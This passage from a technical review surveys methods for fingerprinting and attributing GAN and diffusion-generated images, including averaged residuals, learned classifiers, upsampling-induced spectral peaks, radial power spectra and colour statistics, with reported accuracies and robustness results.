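With f for the denoising filter, the residual of an image X is R = X − f(X). Marra and colleagues assume that each residual is the sum of a fixed pattern F, present in every image from that GAN, and noise W that changes from image to image. The average of N residuals is then

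$$\hat{F} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i = F + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} W_i$$

Averaging N residuals leaves F unchanged, because every residual contains it. The noise is positive in some images and negative in others, so much of it cancels, and its standard deviation shrinks by a factor of the square root of N, which is 22.6 for 512 residuals. Suppose F moves each pixel up or down by half a grey level and the noise in each residual has a standard deviation of 5, ten times the strength of F. Averaging 512 residuals reduces that standard deviation to 0.22, less than half the strength of F.

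To test a new image, an analyst computes the correlation between its residual and the averaged fingerprint. This means subtracting the mean from each, scaling both to length 1, multiplying them pixel by pixel and adding up the products. The result lies between −1 and 1 and is close to 0 for unrelated patterns. A single residual is mostly noise, but summing over the whole image makes even a weak match detectable. In the example, a grey-scale image of 256×256 pixels would correlate with its own GAN's fingerprint at about 0.09. If the noise were independent from pixel to pixel, the correlation for an unrelated image would rarely exceed 0.01.

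Marra and colleagues first tested this on a CycleGAN that turns oranges into apples and a ProGAN that generates kitchens. Averages of 2 or 8 residuals looked like noise, but averages of 512 showed stable, nearly periodic patterns. (The paper's formula has the noise energy falling as 2^−N, whereas averaging N independent residuals would reduce it as 1/N. The two agree if N in the formula counts doublings of the number of images.) New residuals correlated clearly with their own GAN's fingerprint, while their correlations with the other GAN's fingerprint scattered around zero. The AUC for separating the two sets of correlations was 0.990 for CycleGAN and 0.998 for ProGAN. If both sets are normally distributed with equal variance, their means are 3.3 and 4.1 standard deviations apart, respectively.

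The ProGAN pattern was easier to recognise than the CycleGAN pattern even though it had less than a quarter of the energy, so recognition depends on how strong a fingerprint is relative to the noise around it. The two GANs differ in architecture, task and training images, so comparing them can't establish which of these gave them separate fingerprints.

### Twenty GAN sources and two cameras

The larger experiment had 22 sources: nine CycleGANs, six ProGANs, five StarGAN edits and two Nikon cameras. For each source, Marra and colleagues took 1,000 images of 256×256 pixels, estimated the fingerprint from 512 of them and tested on the other 488. They assigned each test image to the nearest fingerprint and were right 90.3% of the time, compared with 4.5% for random guessing.

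Cameras usually save photographs as JPEG files, so traces of compression could have distinguished the real images from the generated ones. When Marra and colleagues compressed the GAN images too, at JPEG quality 95, accuracy fell only to 90.1%. Quality 95 is very light compression, however, and they left stronger compression, resizing and blurring to later work.

Residuals correlated best with their own source's fingerprint, but also slightly with those of other sources that had the same architecture. This correlation across sources was strongest among the StarGAN edits, which all come from one generator. The CycleGANs and ProGANs each have separate weights, so any correlation within either group suggests that part of the trace comes from the architecture or from something else they share. GAN images and photographs showed no significant correlation with each other.

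StarGAN also exposes a weakness in the method. The nearest-fingerprint rule often confused the "male" and "smiling" edits, as expected if the fingerprint depends on the weights, which the edits share. Yet it separated black, blond and brown hair almost perfectly. The averaged residual must therefore contain information about the requested edit as well as the network. If the faces are always centred in the same place, the edge of the hair can survive averaging, as a noise pattern does.

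### A classifier in place of the average

In *Attributing Fake Images to GANs*, Yu, Davis and Fritz (2018) train a neural network to learn which features identify an image's source. Their classifier turns an image into 512 numbers, which they call the image's fingerprint. For each source, the last layer holds 512 weights, which serve as the model's fingerprint. The classifier scores each source by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and summing the results, then picks the source with the highest score.

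The next experiments varied one aspect of GAN training at a time. The architecture test used ProGAN, SNGAN, CramerGAN and MMDGAN, all trained on the same photographs. The training-data test used ten ProGANs whose training sets of 100,000 photographs differed from a base set by between 1 and 100,000 images. The random-seed test used ten ProGANs trained on the same data with different seeds, the numbers that fix a network's starting weights. Each test also included real photographs as a class. The classifier was trained on 100,000 images per source and tested on 10,000. The images were either celebrity faces from the CelebA collection or bedrooms from the LSUN collection.

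| Accuracy (%) | Classifier, faces | Classifier, bedrooms | Averaged residuals, faces | Averaged residuals, bedrooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the architecture differs | 99.43 | 98.58 | 86.61 | 67.84 |
| Only the training data differ | 99.50 | 97.66 | 92.28 | 70.55 |
| Only the seed differs | 99.14 | 97.04 | 89.40 | 69.73 |

The strongest quantitative evidence for the view that each GAN has its own fingerprint comes from Yu and colleagues. Their classifier could tell apart ProGANs whose training sets differed by a single photograph. They explain that the different photograph changes one weight update, which alters the rest of training and leads to different final weights. As a check, they trained two ProGANs with the same seed and data, and the classifier did no better than chance at telling them apart.

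The architecture test doesn't cleanly isolate architecture, because it includes CramerGAN and MMDGAN, which *Deepfake Network Architecture Attribution* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) treats as one architecture with two different losses. This hardly affects the conclusion, since changing the seed alone produced a new fingerprint.

Most of the trace is small in scale. For the ten seeds, the classifier reached 99.2% accuracy on faces with patches of 24×24 pixels and 89.6% with patches of 10×10. Bedrooms needed larger patches, as accuracy with 10×10 patches was only 18.3%. The classifier also did well on a subset of generated images that most closely resembled real photographs, so it wasn't relying on visible flaws.

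The classifier still reached 67.4% on faces after Yu and colleagues shrank the images to 8×8 pixels, compared with 9.1% for guessing among eleven classes. Hardly any fine noise pattern can survive at that size, so the classifier must have learned something coarser, perhaps the colours or layouts that each ProGAN tends to produce. Such features still identify the model, but they aren't a trace that stays the same whatever the image depicts.

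Yu and colleagues also altered the test images of faces, and then retrained the classifier on images altered in the same way:

| Accuracy (%) on ten seeds and real faces | Averaged residuals | Classifier | Classifier, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added noise | 57.9 | 9.1 | 93.0 |
| Blur | 27.4 | 49.6 | 97.2 |
| Cropping, then resizing to the old size | 9.8 | 46.8 | 98.3 |
| JPEG at quality 10 to 75 | 26.2 | 8.8 | 88.0 |
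| Random combinations, including new lighting | 19.9 | 19.3 | 72.6 |

The averaged residual fails on cropped images because the correlation compares pixels at the same positions, and a shift of even a few pixels misaligns them. JPEG compression and noise reduced the original classifier's accuracy to chance. The recovery after retraining shows that much of the evidence survived compression, but also that whoever trains the classifier has to anticipate the damage.

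### Separate marks and shared components

Yang and colleagues asked whether GANs with the same architecture also share a fingerprint. They cut face images into a 4×4 grid, trained a classifier on patches from one position, and tested it on patches from all sixteen. A classifier trained to tell apart four ProGANs with different seeds had high accuracy at the position used in training, but its accuracy dropped sharply elsewhere. Accuracy stayed above 90% at every position when the classifier was trained to tell apart four architectures instead.

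The trace of the architecture thus appears throughout the image, while the trace of the weights seems to depend more on the part of the face. Maps of the regions Yu's classifier relied on support this, since they concentrate on areas such as the eyes and mouth. Yang and colleagues also found that the classifier's features no longer separated the architectures when they tested it on versions of the GANs with a new seed, loss or training set. A classifier can therefore be nearly perfect at identifying known models and still have learned little that applies to other versions of them.

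*Fighting Deepfakes by Detecting GAN DCT Anomalies*, by Giudice, Guarnera and Battiato (2021), found differences between architectures with a much simpler statistic. They applied the cosine transform used in JPEG to each 8×8 block and measured how widely each of the 63 non-constant coefficients varies over an image. The average profiles of StarGAN, StyleGAN and three other face generators differed, and one coefficient was often enough to roughly separate generated faces from real ones. However, the CelebA photographs were JPEG files of 178×218 pixels, while the StarGAN images measured 256×256. Size and compression also affect these coefficients, so the generator may not account for all of the difference.

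If all traces were specific to individual networks, a detector trained on one ProGAN would fail even on a second ProGAN that differed only in its seed. Marra and colleagues took the poor results of earlier detectors on unfamiliar architectures as a sign of such model-specific traces. But accurate attribution doesn't imply that a detector will fail on other networks. Training a classifier to tell ten ProGANs apart doesn't favor features that all ten share, because those features don't help distinguish them.

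The two kinds of trace can coexist. Suppose each ProGAN's fingerprint is C + S, where C is common to all ProGANs and S is unrelated from one to the next. If C holds a fifth of the fingerprint's energy, the fingerprints of two ProGANs correlate at 0.2. An image's residual then correlates with the other ProGAN's fingerprint a fifth as strongly as with the fingerprint of the ProGAN that made it. The nearest-fingerprint rule will still usually identify the right network, while a detector that has learned C will detect images from either one. Marra and colleagues found weak correlations of this form between networks with the same architecture.

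The two parts may even arise in the same layers. For *Model Synthesis for Zero-Shot Model Attribution*, Yang, Cao and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier to separate two ProGANs of identical design by their spectra. When they swapped the last two blocks of layers between the networks, the classifier assigned about 90% of the images to the network that had supplied those blocks. Most of the difference between the two models therefore came from the learned weights near the output, although every ProGAN has the same kinds of layers there.

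### A formal definition

For Marra and colleagues a fingerprint is an average image, and for Yu and colleagues it is a row of weights in a classifier. It isn't obvious that they were measuring the same thing. Song, Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed (2024), in *ManiFPT*, proposed a definition that doesn't depend on either method. Let M be the thin sheet, or manifold, on which they assume real images lie. For a generated image x, let x* be the closest point on M. The artifact of x and the fingerprint of the generator G are

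$$a(x) = x - x^*, \qquad F_G = \{\,a(x) : x \text{ is an image that } G \text{ can produce}\,\}$$

If a generated row of pixels is 0.2, 0.9, 0.4 and the nearest real row is 0.2, 1.0, 0.4, the artifact is the difference between them, 0, −0.1, 0. The fingerprint is the set of all such differences, so it can vary with the content of the image, as the traces of the weights did in the patch experiment.

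The definition is narrower than the everyday sense of "fingerprint". A GAN that only repeated a few flawless faces would have zero artifacts and so no fingerprint. In practice nobody has the full set M, so Song and colleagues used the nearest photograph in the training set, measuring distance in the pixels, in the spectrum or in the features of a pretrained network. A new genuine photograph also differs from its nearest neighbour in a finite collection, so the difference alone doesn't show that an image was generated. A classifier still has to learn which differences are typical of which generator.

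Song and colleagues tested this on GANs, diffusion models and two other families, always comparing generators trained on the same photographs. With twelve generators of CIFAR-10 images and the real images as a thirteenth class, the best version of their method identified the source correctly 72.0% of the time, compared with 62.0% for Yu's method. Song and Itti (2025), in *Riemannian-Geometric Fingerprints of Generative Models*, raised the accuracy to 78.2% by replacing straight-line distances with distances along a learned curved surface. On generators of 256×256-pixel faces, they reached 67.1%.

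Oddly, Yu's method separated ten almost identical ProGANs with 99% accuracy but twelve quite different generators with only 62%. Small image size can't fully explain the lower score, since the method also reached only 60.5% on the larger faces. Neither comparison isolates the cause, but more recent results make it unlikely that the generators lack distinctive traces.

Song and colleagues also grouped the artifacts by similarity and compared the groups with the generators' design choices. Upsampling type and loss function matched the groups best, with average scores of 0.64 and 0.61 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. So even artifacts defined to tell models apart reflect components that several models share.

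### Attribution of recent generators

The strongest attribution results now come from diffusion models. In *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images*, Livne, Jevnisek and Avidan (2026) cut each image into 64×64-pixel patches, classified every patch with a small convolutional network and averaged the scores. This identified the correct generator for 98.9% of images from 25 generators given the same captions, compared with 91.9% from a single patch. On images collected from varied sources and made by 27 open and commercial generators, accuracy was 95.0%.

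To test whether the trace causes the attribution, they also took the fine detail of a generated image and added it to the coarse content of a photograph, a plain grey field or another generator's image. As they strengthened the transplanted detail, the network increasingly attributed the result to the detail's source generator. The effect weakened but persisted when they shuffled the detail in blocks of 8×8 pixels. The network was therefore responding mostly to local texture, whatever the picture showed.

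Compression and blur remove fine texture first. Livne and colleagues trained another version on a mixture of clean, compressed, blurred and resized images. Its accuracy was 98.0% on clean images and fell gradually as JPEG compression, blur, resizing and cropping became stronger, with heavy blur the hardest case. It had learned to use coarser traces. With the upper half of the frequencies removed, it still classified 83.3% of images correctly, compared with 13.8% for the version trained only on clean images. Each test image had only one kind of damage, whereas a picture that has passed through several websites may have many.

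Blur is a greater problem for methods that depend on the smallest differences in pixel values. *Attribution as Retrieval* (2026) describes a system that compares the lowest bits of an image's pixel values with a database of labelled images, and notes that Gaussian blur directly distorts these bits.

A classifier with a fixed list of sources can't name a generator that isn't on the list. The usual remedy is to compute a fingerprint from a few sample images of the new model and compare other images with it. When Yang, Cao and colleagues did this with ten samples per model, the accuracy of Yu's method fell from 96.3% on the models in its training data to 31.9% on new ones, and the accuracy of averaged residuals fell from 61.0% to 26.7%. Yang, Cao and colleagues then trained their own extractor on 5,760 tiny networks that only copy photographs, covering 288 combinations of upsampling, activation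 and other layers with 20 seeds each. The extractor identified the new models 93.2% of the time, although its training included no real image generators. This suggests that individual fingerprints come largely from new combinations of familiar network components.

Chen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprints Run in the Family*, returned to averaging, but used features from a trained detector instead of residuals. They asked whether a set of images came from one of 12 known generators or from one of 29 others. With eight images per set, the AUC was 0.89 across ten kinds of processing, including compression and blur, but it was only 0.63 with a single image. The method also needs reference images processed in the same way as the images in question. With unprocessed references, false alarms rose from 2% to 35%.

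Experiments with related models show how closely a fingerprint is tied to one set of weights. Many of today's generators are modified copies of a few base models. Lightly modified copies and merged models kept the fingerprint of their base in 551 of 576 sets, but copies heavily retrained for a new visual style, such as anime, kept it in 1 of 360. For Playground v2, the weights mattered more than the architecture. Its developers used the architecture of SDXL, another model, but trained Playground v2 from scratch, and its fingerprint was as far from SDXL's as from those of older Stable Diffusion models.

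Other cases suggest that the fingerprint comes from a single component. Stable Diffusion first makes a compressed version of the picture, and a separate network, the decoder, turns it into pixels. When Chen and colleagues gave version 1.5 the decoder of version 2.1, all 24 sets of its images matched version 2.1. A model's settings matter too. Livne and colleagues could not examine them because their main benchmark had only one configuration per generator. When SDXL made images at 512 pixels, none of its sets matched the fingerprint on file for SDXL. For two newer families, Chen and colleagues also recorded the base models' fingerprints at lower resolutions, and the method then traced 182 of 192 sets from related models to the right family.

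## The view that shared upsampling layers leave a shared trace

GANs differ in their losses, training data and size, but nearly all of them enlarge a small grid of values in steps, and they use only a few methods to do it. *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition* (Frank, Eisenhofer and colleagues, 2020) divides well-known GANs into two groups. DCGAN, CycleGAN, CramerGAN and MMDGAN use transposed convolutions. ProGAN, StyleGAN and BigGAN enlarge the grid by a fixed rule and then apply a learned filter. The fixed rule either copies each value into the new positions beside it (nearest-neighbour upsampling) or blends neighbouring values (bilinear upsampling).

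If upsampling layers leave a trace, all generators with the same layers should share it, including GANs with unrelated weights and generators that aren't GANs. This would also explain why Song and colleagues, who set out to tell generators apart, found that the generators' artifacts grouped best by type of upsampling.

### Checkerboard patterns

The first evidence was a faint checkerboard visible in the output of many image-generating networks, especially in areas of strong colour. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) traced it to transposed convolution, which can be pictured as inserting zeros between values and then sliding a filter along the result. For example, a row of 1s becomes 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. A filter of three ones adds the three values it covers, so it outputs 1 when centred on a 1 and 2 when centred on a zero. The flat row has become 1, 2,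 1, 2. In two dimensions the unevenness multiplies, and some pixels come out four times as strong as others.

A flat row of values comes out uneven by default when the filter's width isn't a multiple of the spacing between the original values. When it is a multiple, as with a width of 4 and a spacing of 2, each output adds up two weights, either the first and third or the second and fourth. The row then stays flat only if those two sums are equal, a balance the network has to learn and maintain during training. Odena and colleagues found that networks with such filters still often learn unbalanced weights, though the resulting pattern is milder.

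The checkerboard also appeared in GANs before any training, when the weights were still random, if the last one or two layers were transposed convolutions. It was absent, before and after training, if every layer used nearest-neighbour upsampling followed by a filter. The same change removed it from a network that redraws photographs in the style of a painting. So the pattern comes from a layer and doesn't require adversarial training. Training can add to it, though. When the discriminator's first layer moved its filter two pixels at a time, the gradients it passed back were uneven, and the generator learned a strong pattern with a period of two pixels.

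### Inserted zeros and the spectrum

Zhang, Karaman and Chang (2019), in *Detecting and Simulating Artifacts in GAN Fake Images (Extended Version)*, worked out what the inserted zeros do to the spectrum. A row x of N values has the Fourier transform

$$X(k) = \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x(n)\, e^{-2\pi i kn/N}$$

where k is the number of cycles across the row. Inserting a zero after each value gives a row x′ of 2N values, with x′(2n) = x(n) and zeros at the odd positions. The zeros add nothing to the sum, so

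$$X'(k) = \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x(n)\, e^{-2\pi i k(2n)/(2N)} = \sum_{n=0}^{N-1} x(n)\, e^{-2\pi i kn/N}$$

For k below N, this is X(k). In the upper half, k = k′ + N, where k′ is below N. Each term then gains a factor of e^(−2πin), which equals 1 for every whole number n, so X′(k′ + N) = X(k′) and the new spectrum consists of two copies of the old one, end to end.

In the smallest example, the row (3, 1) has the spectrum (4, 2), the sum and difference of its two values. With zeros inserted, the row becomes (3, 0, 1, 0) and its spectrum becomes (4, 2, 4, 2). The third entry measures two cycles across the row, the fastest alternation possible with four values. The inserted zeros create this alternation and make its entry as large as the first, which measures average brightness.

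The filter that follows has to remove the copy. Nearest-neighbour upsampling is the same as inserting zeros and then applying a fixed filter of two ones, which turns (3, 0, 1, 0) into (3, 3, 1, 1). The spectrum of the filtered signal has magnitudes of 8, 2.83, 0 and 2.83. The filter weakens the copy relative to the original half but does not remove it completely.

Four values are too few to show the leftover clearly, because one cycle and three cycles are the same wave read in opposite directions. Suppose instead that the small grid contains a ripple that repeats every 8 pixels. After upsampling, the ripple repeats every 16 pixels, and its copy repeats about every 2.3. Nearest-neighbour upsampling leaves the copy at about 20% of the ripple's strength. A transposed convolution has a learned filter, so it may not suppress the copy at all. Zhang and colleagues point out that a filter can also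 suppress too much, which blurs the image and makes it easy to recognise as fake.

In two dimensions, inserting zeros both ways produces four copies of the spectrum. Most of the strength of a typical grid lies near zero frequency, so the bright centre of each copy stands out as an isolated peak. These peaks correspond to the checkerboard pattern in the pixels. One upsampling step puts peaks at a period of two pixels, at the edges of the spectrum. The next step doubles the period of those peaks to four and adds new ones at two. On a spectrum drawn with zero frequency in the middle, a period of four lies a quarter and three-quarters of the way across. Zhang and colleagues found bright blobs at those positions in the spectrum of a face from a generator with two upsampling steps.

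### AutoGAN

If the trace comes from the layers, a detector could learn it without any images from the GAN it is meant to detect. Zhang and colleagues built AutoGAN to test this. It has the same generator design as CycleGAN, but it learns to reproduce its input photograph rather than change it, as CycleGAN does when it turns a horse into a zebra. Its loss combines the usual GAN loss with the sum of absolute differences between input and output, multiplied by 0.5. The output looks almost identical to the original photograph but has passed through the upsampling layers. A classifier then learns to separate photographs from their reconstructions, and because both show the same scenes, it can rely little on content.

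The classifier was a ResNet-34, a standard image network, pretrained on ImageNet. Its input was either the pixels or the logarithm of each colour channel's spectrum. The test images came from 14 CycleGAN categories, including horses, apples, satellite maps and Monet paintings, each with real images and CycleGAN fakes. Each classifier was trained on one category and tested on all 14. The first column of figures below is for classifiers trained on horses, and the second averages the published results over all 14 training categories.

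| Mean accuracy on 14 categories (%) | Trained on horses | Average over training categories |
|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN fakes, pixels | 81.2 | 70.8 |
| CycleGAN fakes, spectra | 92.9 | 82.6 |
| AutoGAN fakes, pixels | 65.3 | 61.0 |
| AutoGAN fakes, spectra | 94.0 | 70.7 |

When the training images were of horses, simulated fakes worked slightly better than real CycleGAN output, even though the classifier trained on them had never seen a CycleGAN image. But results varied widely with the choice of training images, and AutoGAN spectra gave 96.1% with general photographs and 49.1% with building façades. Zhang and colleagues attribute the spread to how varied the training spectra were, and note that heavy compression had already removed fine detail from the apple and orange pictures. An AutoGAN trained on 4,000 varied photographs from MS COCO reached 92.3%.

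The advantage of spectra over pixels is more consistent, though three failed pixel classifiers exaggerate it. These three, trained on ukiyo-e prints, Van Gogh and Cézanne, have identical scores in every category, as they would if each gave every image the same label.

In the most informative test, Zhang and colleagues changed only the upsampling, training new CycleGANs with nearest-neighbour layers in place of transposed convolutions. A spectrum classifier trained on the transposed-convolution version was right 93.1% of the time on that version and 54.0% on the other, little better than guessing. A classifier trained on the nearest-neighbour version transferred better, scoring 97.5% on that version and 89.4% on the transposed-convolution one. Training on both versions fixed the poor transfer. The trace therefore depends on the type of upsampling. This fits AutoGAN's success on StarGAN and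 failure on GauGAN, which has a different upsampler.

JPEG compression reduced the accuracy of the spectrum classifier trained on horse images from 92.9% to 48.1%, and resizing reduced it to 74.8%. Retraining on processed images raised accuracy to 89.3% on compressed images and 97.3% on resized ones. But the paper describes processing only the fakes, so the retrained classifier may have learned to recognise compression and resizing. That would explain why it did better on resized images than the original classifier did on unprocessed ones.

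### The radial power spectrum

A 1024×1024 image has a spectrum of more than a million values. Durall, Keuper and Keuper (2020), in *Watch your Up-Convolution*, reduced it to a single curve. All the points on a circle around the centre of a spectrum have the same spatial frequency and differ only in direction. Adding up the squared strength F around each circle of radius r gives the radial power spectrum:

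$$S(r) = \int_0^{2\pi} |F(r\cos\phi,\; r\sin\phi)|^2 \, d\phi$$

For photographs, the curve falls steadily, roughly as a power of the frequency. Isolated peaks almost vanish in the sum, so the curve shows a general excess or shortage of fine detail more clearly than a checkerboard pattern.

To isolate a single upsampling step, Durall and colleagues first shrank photographs to half size and trained a small network to restore them. The restored images had far too much high-frequency energy when the network used a transposed convolution, and too little when it used interpolation (copying or blending pixels, then applying a learned filter). The learned filters in these networks usually measure 3×3, which is too small to reshape such a wide band of frequencies. The researchers then added a loss term that penalised departures from the average spectrum of real photographs. A single 3×3 layer still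 couldn't correct the spectrum, however heavily they weighted the new term, but three layers of 5×5 filters largely could.

They then used the curve to detect fakes. The first test used 1024-pixel faces, half from two photographic datasets and half from two sources of generated faces. With 4,000 images, 800 of them for testing, a simple classifier called a support vector machine labelled every test image correctly. The paper also reports 100% accuracy with only 20 images, but an 80–20 split would leave just four for testing. Accuracy was also 100% on 128-pixel faces from DCGAN, DRAGAN, LSGAN and WGAN-GP, using 2,000 images. It was 85% on single frames from face-swap videos, where only the inner part of the face is fake.

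The two perfect scores come from opposite deviations. The four GANs produced too much high-frequency energy, and the generated 1024-pixel faces had too little. Durall and colleagues infer that the faces were generated with interpolation or blurred afterwards. A classifier trained on one group would probably mislabel the other, but they do not report testing this.

Dzanic, Shah and Witherden (2020), in *Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies in Deep Network Generated Images*, reduced the curve further, to two numbers. They averaged the strength around each circle and fitted a power law to the top quarter of the frequency range:

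$$c(k) \approx b_1 \left(\frac{k}{0.75}\right)^{b_2}, \qquad 0.75 \le k \le 1$$

Here k is the frequency as a fraction of its maximum, b₁ measures the amount of fine detail, and the exponent b₂ measures how fast that detail fades. In real photographs b₂ was initially about −4, which would reduce the strength to 32% by the end of the range. Most of the generated images had exponents between 0 and −1, which would leave at least 75% of the strength. StyleGAN2 was the exception, and its curve flattened only at still higher frequencies.

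Dzanic and colleagues compared 1024-pixel photographs of faces with images from three GANs and from two generators built around autoencoders, VQ-VAE2 and ALAE. Their classifier labelled each image by majority vote among the five training images with the closest values of b₁ and b₂. With 100 training images from most sources, it was right 99.2% of the time. Accuracy fell to 94.4% at JPEG quality 95 and to 83.9% at quality 85, and it was 88.8% on uncompressed 256-pixel images. These lower figures are weaker than they look, because the paper's list of datasets gives equal weight to one real source and five generated ones, so a classifier that called every image fake would score 83.3%.

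Dzanic and colleagues doubt that upsampling causes the slow decay. They accept that it changes the spectrum but found that it did not necessarily change the decay rate. They think the convolution filters are a more likely cause. A 3×3 filter has nine weights but acts on thousands of frequencies, so it can't set the strength of each one independently, and the resulting correlations are greatest at high frequencies. If they are right, the trace still comes from a shared component, but not from upsampling. They also showed that an opponent could evade detection by rescaling the high frequencies of a generated image to follow the decay of a real photograph. This fooled their own classifier without visibly changing the image.

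### Cosine-transform spectra

Frank and colleagues kept the whole two-dimensional spectrum, so they could see the peaks that a radial curve averages away. They applied JPEG's cosine transform to entire images instead of 8×8 blocks, then averaged the spectra of 10,000 images per source. The average spectrum of real faces faded smoothly from low to high frequencies, while that of StyleGAN faces had a grid of bright spots and more energy at the highest frequencies.

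To see whether this was specific to one network, they compared dog pictures from BigGAN, ProGAN, StyleGAN and SN-DCGAN, a version of DCGAN with a more tightly constrained discriminator. Grid-like patterns appeared often, though StyleGAN's spectrum was closer to that of real images than the others were.

They then tested how hard it is to separate real from generated faces by using ridge regression, which only compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold. With 16,000 real faces and 16,000 from StyleGAN, it reached 75.78% accuracy from pixels and 100% from cosine coefficients.

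For a more controlled test, Frank and colleagues trained three StyleGANs on the same 256-pixel bedroom photographs and changed only the upsampling filter. One used nearest-neighbour copying, the standard version added a blur with weights 1, 2, 1, and the third used a wider blur with weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1. The second column of the table gives the results of the earlier ripple calculation for these fixed filters alone.

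| Upsampling | Copy left, relative to the ripple | Accuracy from pixels (%) | Accuracy from cosine coefficients (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 20% | 74.77 | 98.24 |
| Bilinear | 0.8% | 62.13 | 85.96 |
| Wider blur | 0.03% | 52.64 | 84.20 |

The first change weakens the copy and makes detection harder, as the theory predicts. The second change doesn't fit the theory, because the wider blur leaves about a twenty-fifth as much of the copy but lowers accuracy from the cosine coefficients by less than two points. This surprised Frank and colleagues. A small convolutional network still separated all three versions from real photographs perfectly. Either the learned filters restore part of the copy, or the classifiers use other traces as well. The first explanation has some support, because the frequencies that mattered most to a linear classifier for the third version still formed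 a grid.

### A common cause with different traces

Durall and colleagues state the view most strongly, writing that the effect "is independent of the underlying architecture". Frank and colleagues conclude that all GAN architectures show severe artifacts, and they expect their method to keep working because every GAN must turn a few numbers into many pixels. They considered removing upsampling but judged it infeasible because every layer would then have to run at full resolution.

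The mathematics supports a broad claim, because inserting zeros copies the spectrum whatever the weights, loss or training data, and the checkerboard is present before training starts. But the experiments are narrower than "independent of the architecture" suggests. The four GANs that Durall and colleagues trained all used transposed convolutions, and their names refer mostly to differences in loss or training, so they show that the effect persists when the loss changes. When the upsampling did change, the trace changed from an excess of high frequencies to a shortage.

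Frank and colleagues also found evidence for the rival view that each GAN has its own fingerprint. They repeated Yu and colleagues' experiment in telling apart ProGAN, SN-DCGAN, CramerGAN, MMDGAN and real photographs. A network with about 170,000 parameters, roughly 2% as many as Yu's, identified the source of 99.64% of bedroom images from their cosine coefficients. With a fifth of the training data it still reached 99.14%, while the same network using pixels fell to 85.82%. Three of these four GANs use transposed convolutions, so the classifier should have confused them if the layer alone determined the spectrum.

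The spacing of the peaks in the spectrum depends on the number and size of the upsampling steps, which many GANs share, while the peaks' strength depends on the learned filters. Upsampling is therefore a shared cause of detectable traces across GANs, but a detector trained on one GAN has learned a particular set of peaks or deviation in the spectral curve, and it may not recognise images from another.

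Compression, blur and noise also weaken this kind of evidence. When Frank and colleagues altered half of the test images, the same network's accuracy fell to 71.9% with JPEG compression, 61.4% with blur and 49.0% with added noise. Training on altered images raised these figures to 94.8%, 93.6% and 89.6%.

### Spectral cues in the detectors of 2026

Spectral peaks still appear in images from diffusion models and other recent generators. *Beyond Spectral Peaks* (2025) describes them in the image residuals, typically at periods of 4, 8 or 16 pixels, the spacing that repeated twofold upsampling would produce. Passing a photograph through a generator's autoencoder, without any diffusion, leaves similar traces. However, the pattern differs between generators, and *S²F-Net* (2026) argues that better upsampling has suppressed the fixed traces of early GANs. Its detector learns which frequencies to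 attend to and combines them with features from the pixels.

Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SlopeGuard*, use only the slope of the radial spectrum. Across eight generators, they found that the average slope differed between real and generated images, but the size of the difference varied by generator, and the slopes overlapped too much for a single threshold to work for all of them. They therefore added the slope to the features of CLIP, a large network trained to match pictures with captions. This raised mean accuracy on a benchmark of 25 sources of generated images from 78.8% to 83.7%.

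A third candidate for the shared component comes from Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Tail Auxiliary Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection*. They found that in images from GANs, diffusion models and autoregressive models (which build an image piece by piece), the radial spectrum falls as it does in photographs but turns upwards at the highest frequencies. They attribute the upturn to activation functions, the nonlinear steps between a network's filters. A filter can only strengthen or weaken frequencies already present, whereas a nonlinear step creates new ones. Squaring a wave, for example, produces a wave of twice the frequency. When they removed the activation functions from Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, the upturn almost disappeared. Random weights also greatly reduced it, which distinguishes it from the checkerboard. Their mathematical model leaves out upsampling,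 so it can't rule out that upsampling also contributes.

Li and colleagues use the upturn only during training, as an extra target for a network that takes pixels as input. Across nine benchmarks, this raised balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies on real and fake images) from 94.2% to 97.0%. Balanced accuracy was lower, at 96.0%, when the detector also received the spectrum at test time.

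## Statistics of colour and of neighbouring pixels

Besides upsampling, nearly all generators have to turn their internal values into red, green and blue, and they do this differently from a camera. McCloskey and Albright (2018), in *Detecting GAN-generated Imagery using Color Cues*, looked for traces of this step in images from ProGAN. Other researchers compared colours with one another, or each pixel with its neighbours.

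### From internal values to colours

The ProGAN that generates faces has 16 values at every pixel just before its last layer. The last layer computes red, green and blue as three different weighted sums of these values, using the same weights at every pixel. A camera forms colours in a similar way, because the filter over each point on its sensor passes some wavelengths more than others. But a generator's weights can be negative, whereas a filter can't pass a negative amount of light. ProGAN's weights for all three colours also peak at the same one of the 16 values, while the wavelength ranges of a camera's red, green and blue filters overlap only partly.

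McCloskey and Albright expected this overlap to make GAN colours more strongly correlated than a camera's, but overlapping weights don't necessarily make colours correlated. For example, if red is the sum of two values with equal variance and green is their difference, both colours depend on both values but are uncorrelated.

Their other cue comes from normalisation, which keeps a network's internal values in a steady range during training. After each convolution, ProGAN divides the N values at a pixel by their root mean square (a tiny constant, left out here, prevents division by zero):

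$$b_j = \frac{a_j}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{c=1}^{N} a_c^2}}$$

For example, normalisation turns the values 3 and 4 into 0.85 and 1.13, and it turns 30 and 40 into the same pair. In a photographed scene, by contrast, a lamp may be thousands of times brighter than the wall behind it, and the camera's sensor records pure white wherever the light exceeds its range. GAN images should therefore have fewer over-exposed and under-exposed pixels than photographs. This is only a tendency, since large enough weights in the last layer could still produce pure white.

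McCloskey and Albright measured exposure by computing the share of pixels at or above 240, 245, 250 and 255, and the share at or below 0, 5, 10 and 15. They trained a linear classifier on 1,387 ProGAN images and on photographs from ImageNet. For the colour cue, they made a histogram of the pixels' shares of red and green, R/(R+G+B) and G/(R+G+B), and fine-tuned an existing network to classify it. The test images came from a 2018 challenge run by the US standards agency NIST.

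| AUC | Image regions wholly generated or wholly real | Photographs, some with a generated face |
|---|---|---|
| Over-exposed pixels | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Over-exposed and under-exposed pixels | 0.67 | not reported |
| Shares of red and green | 0.56 | 0.54 |

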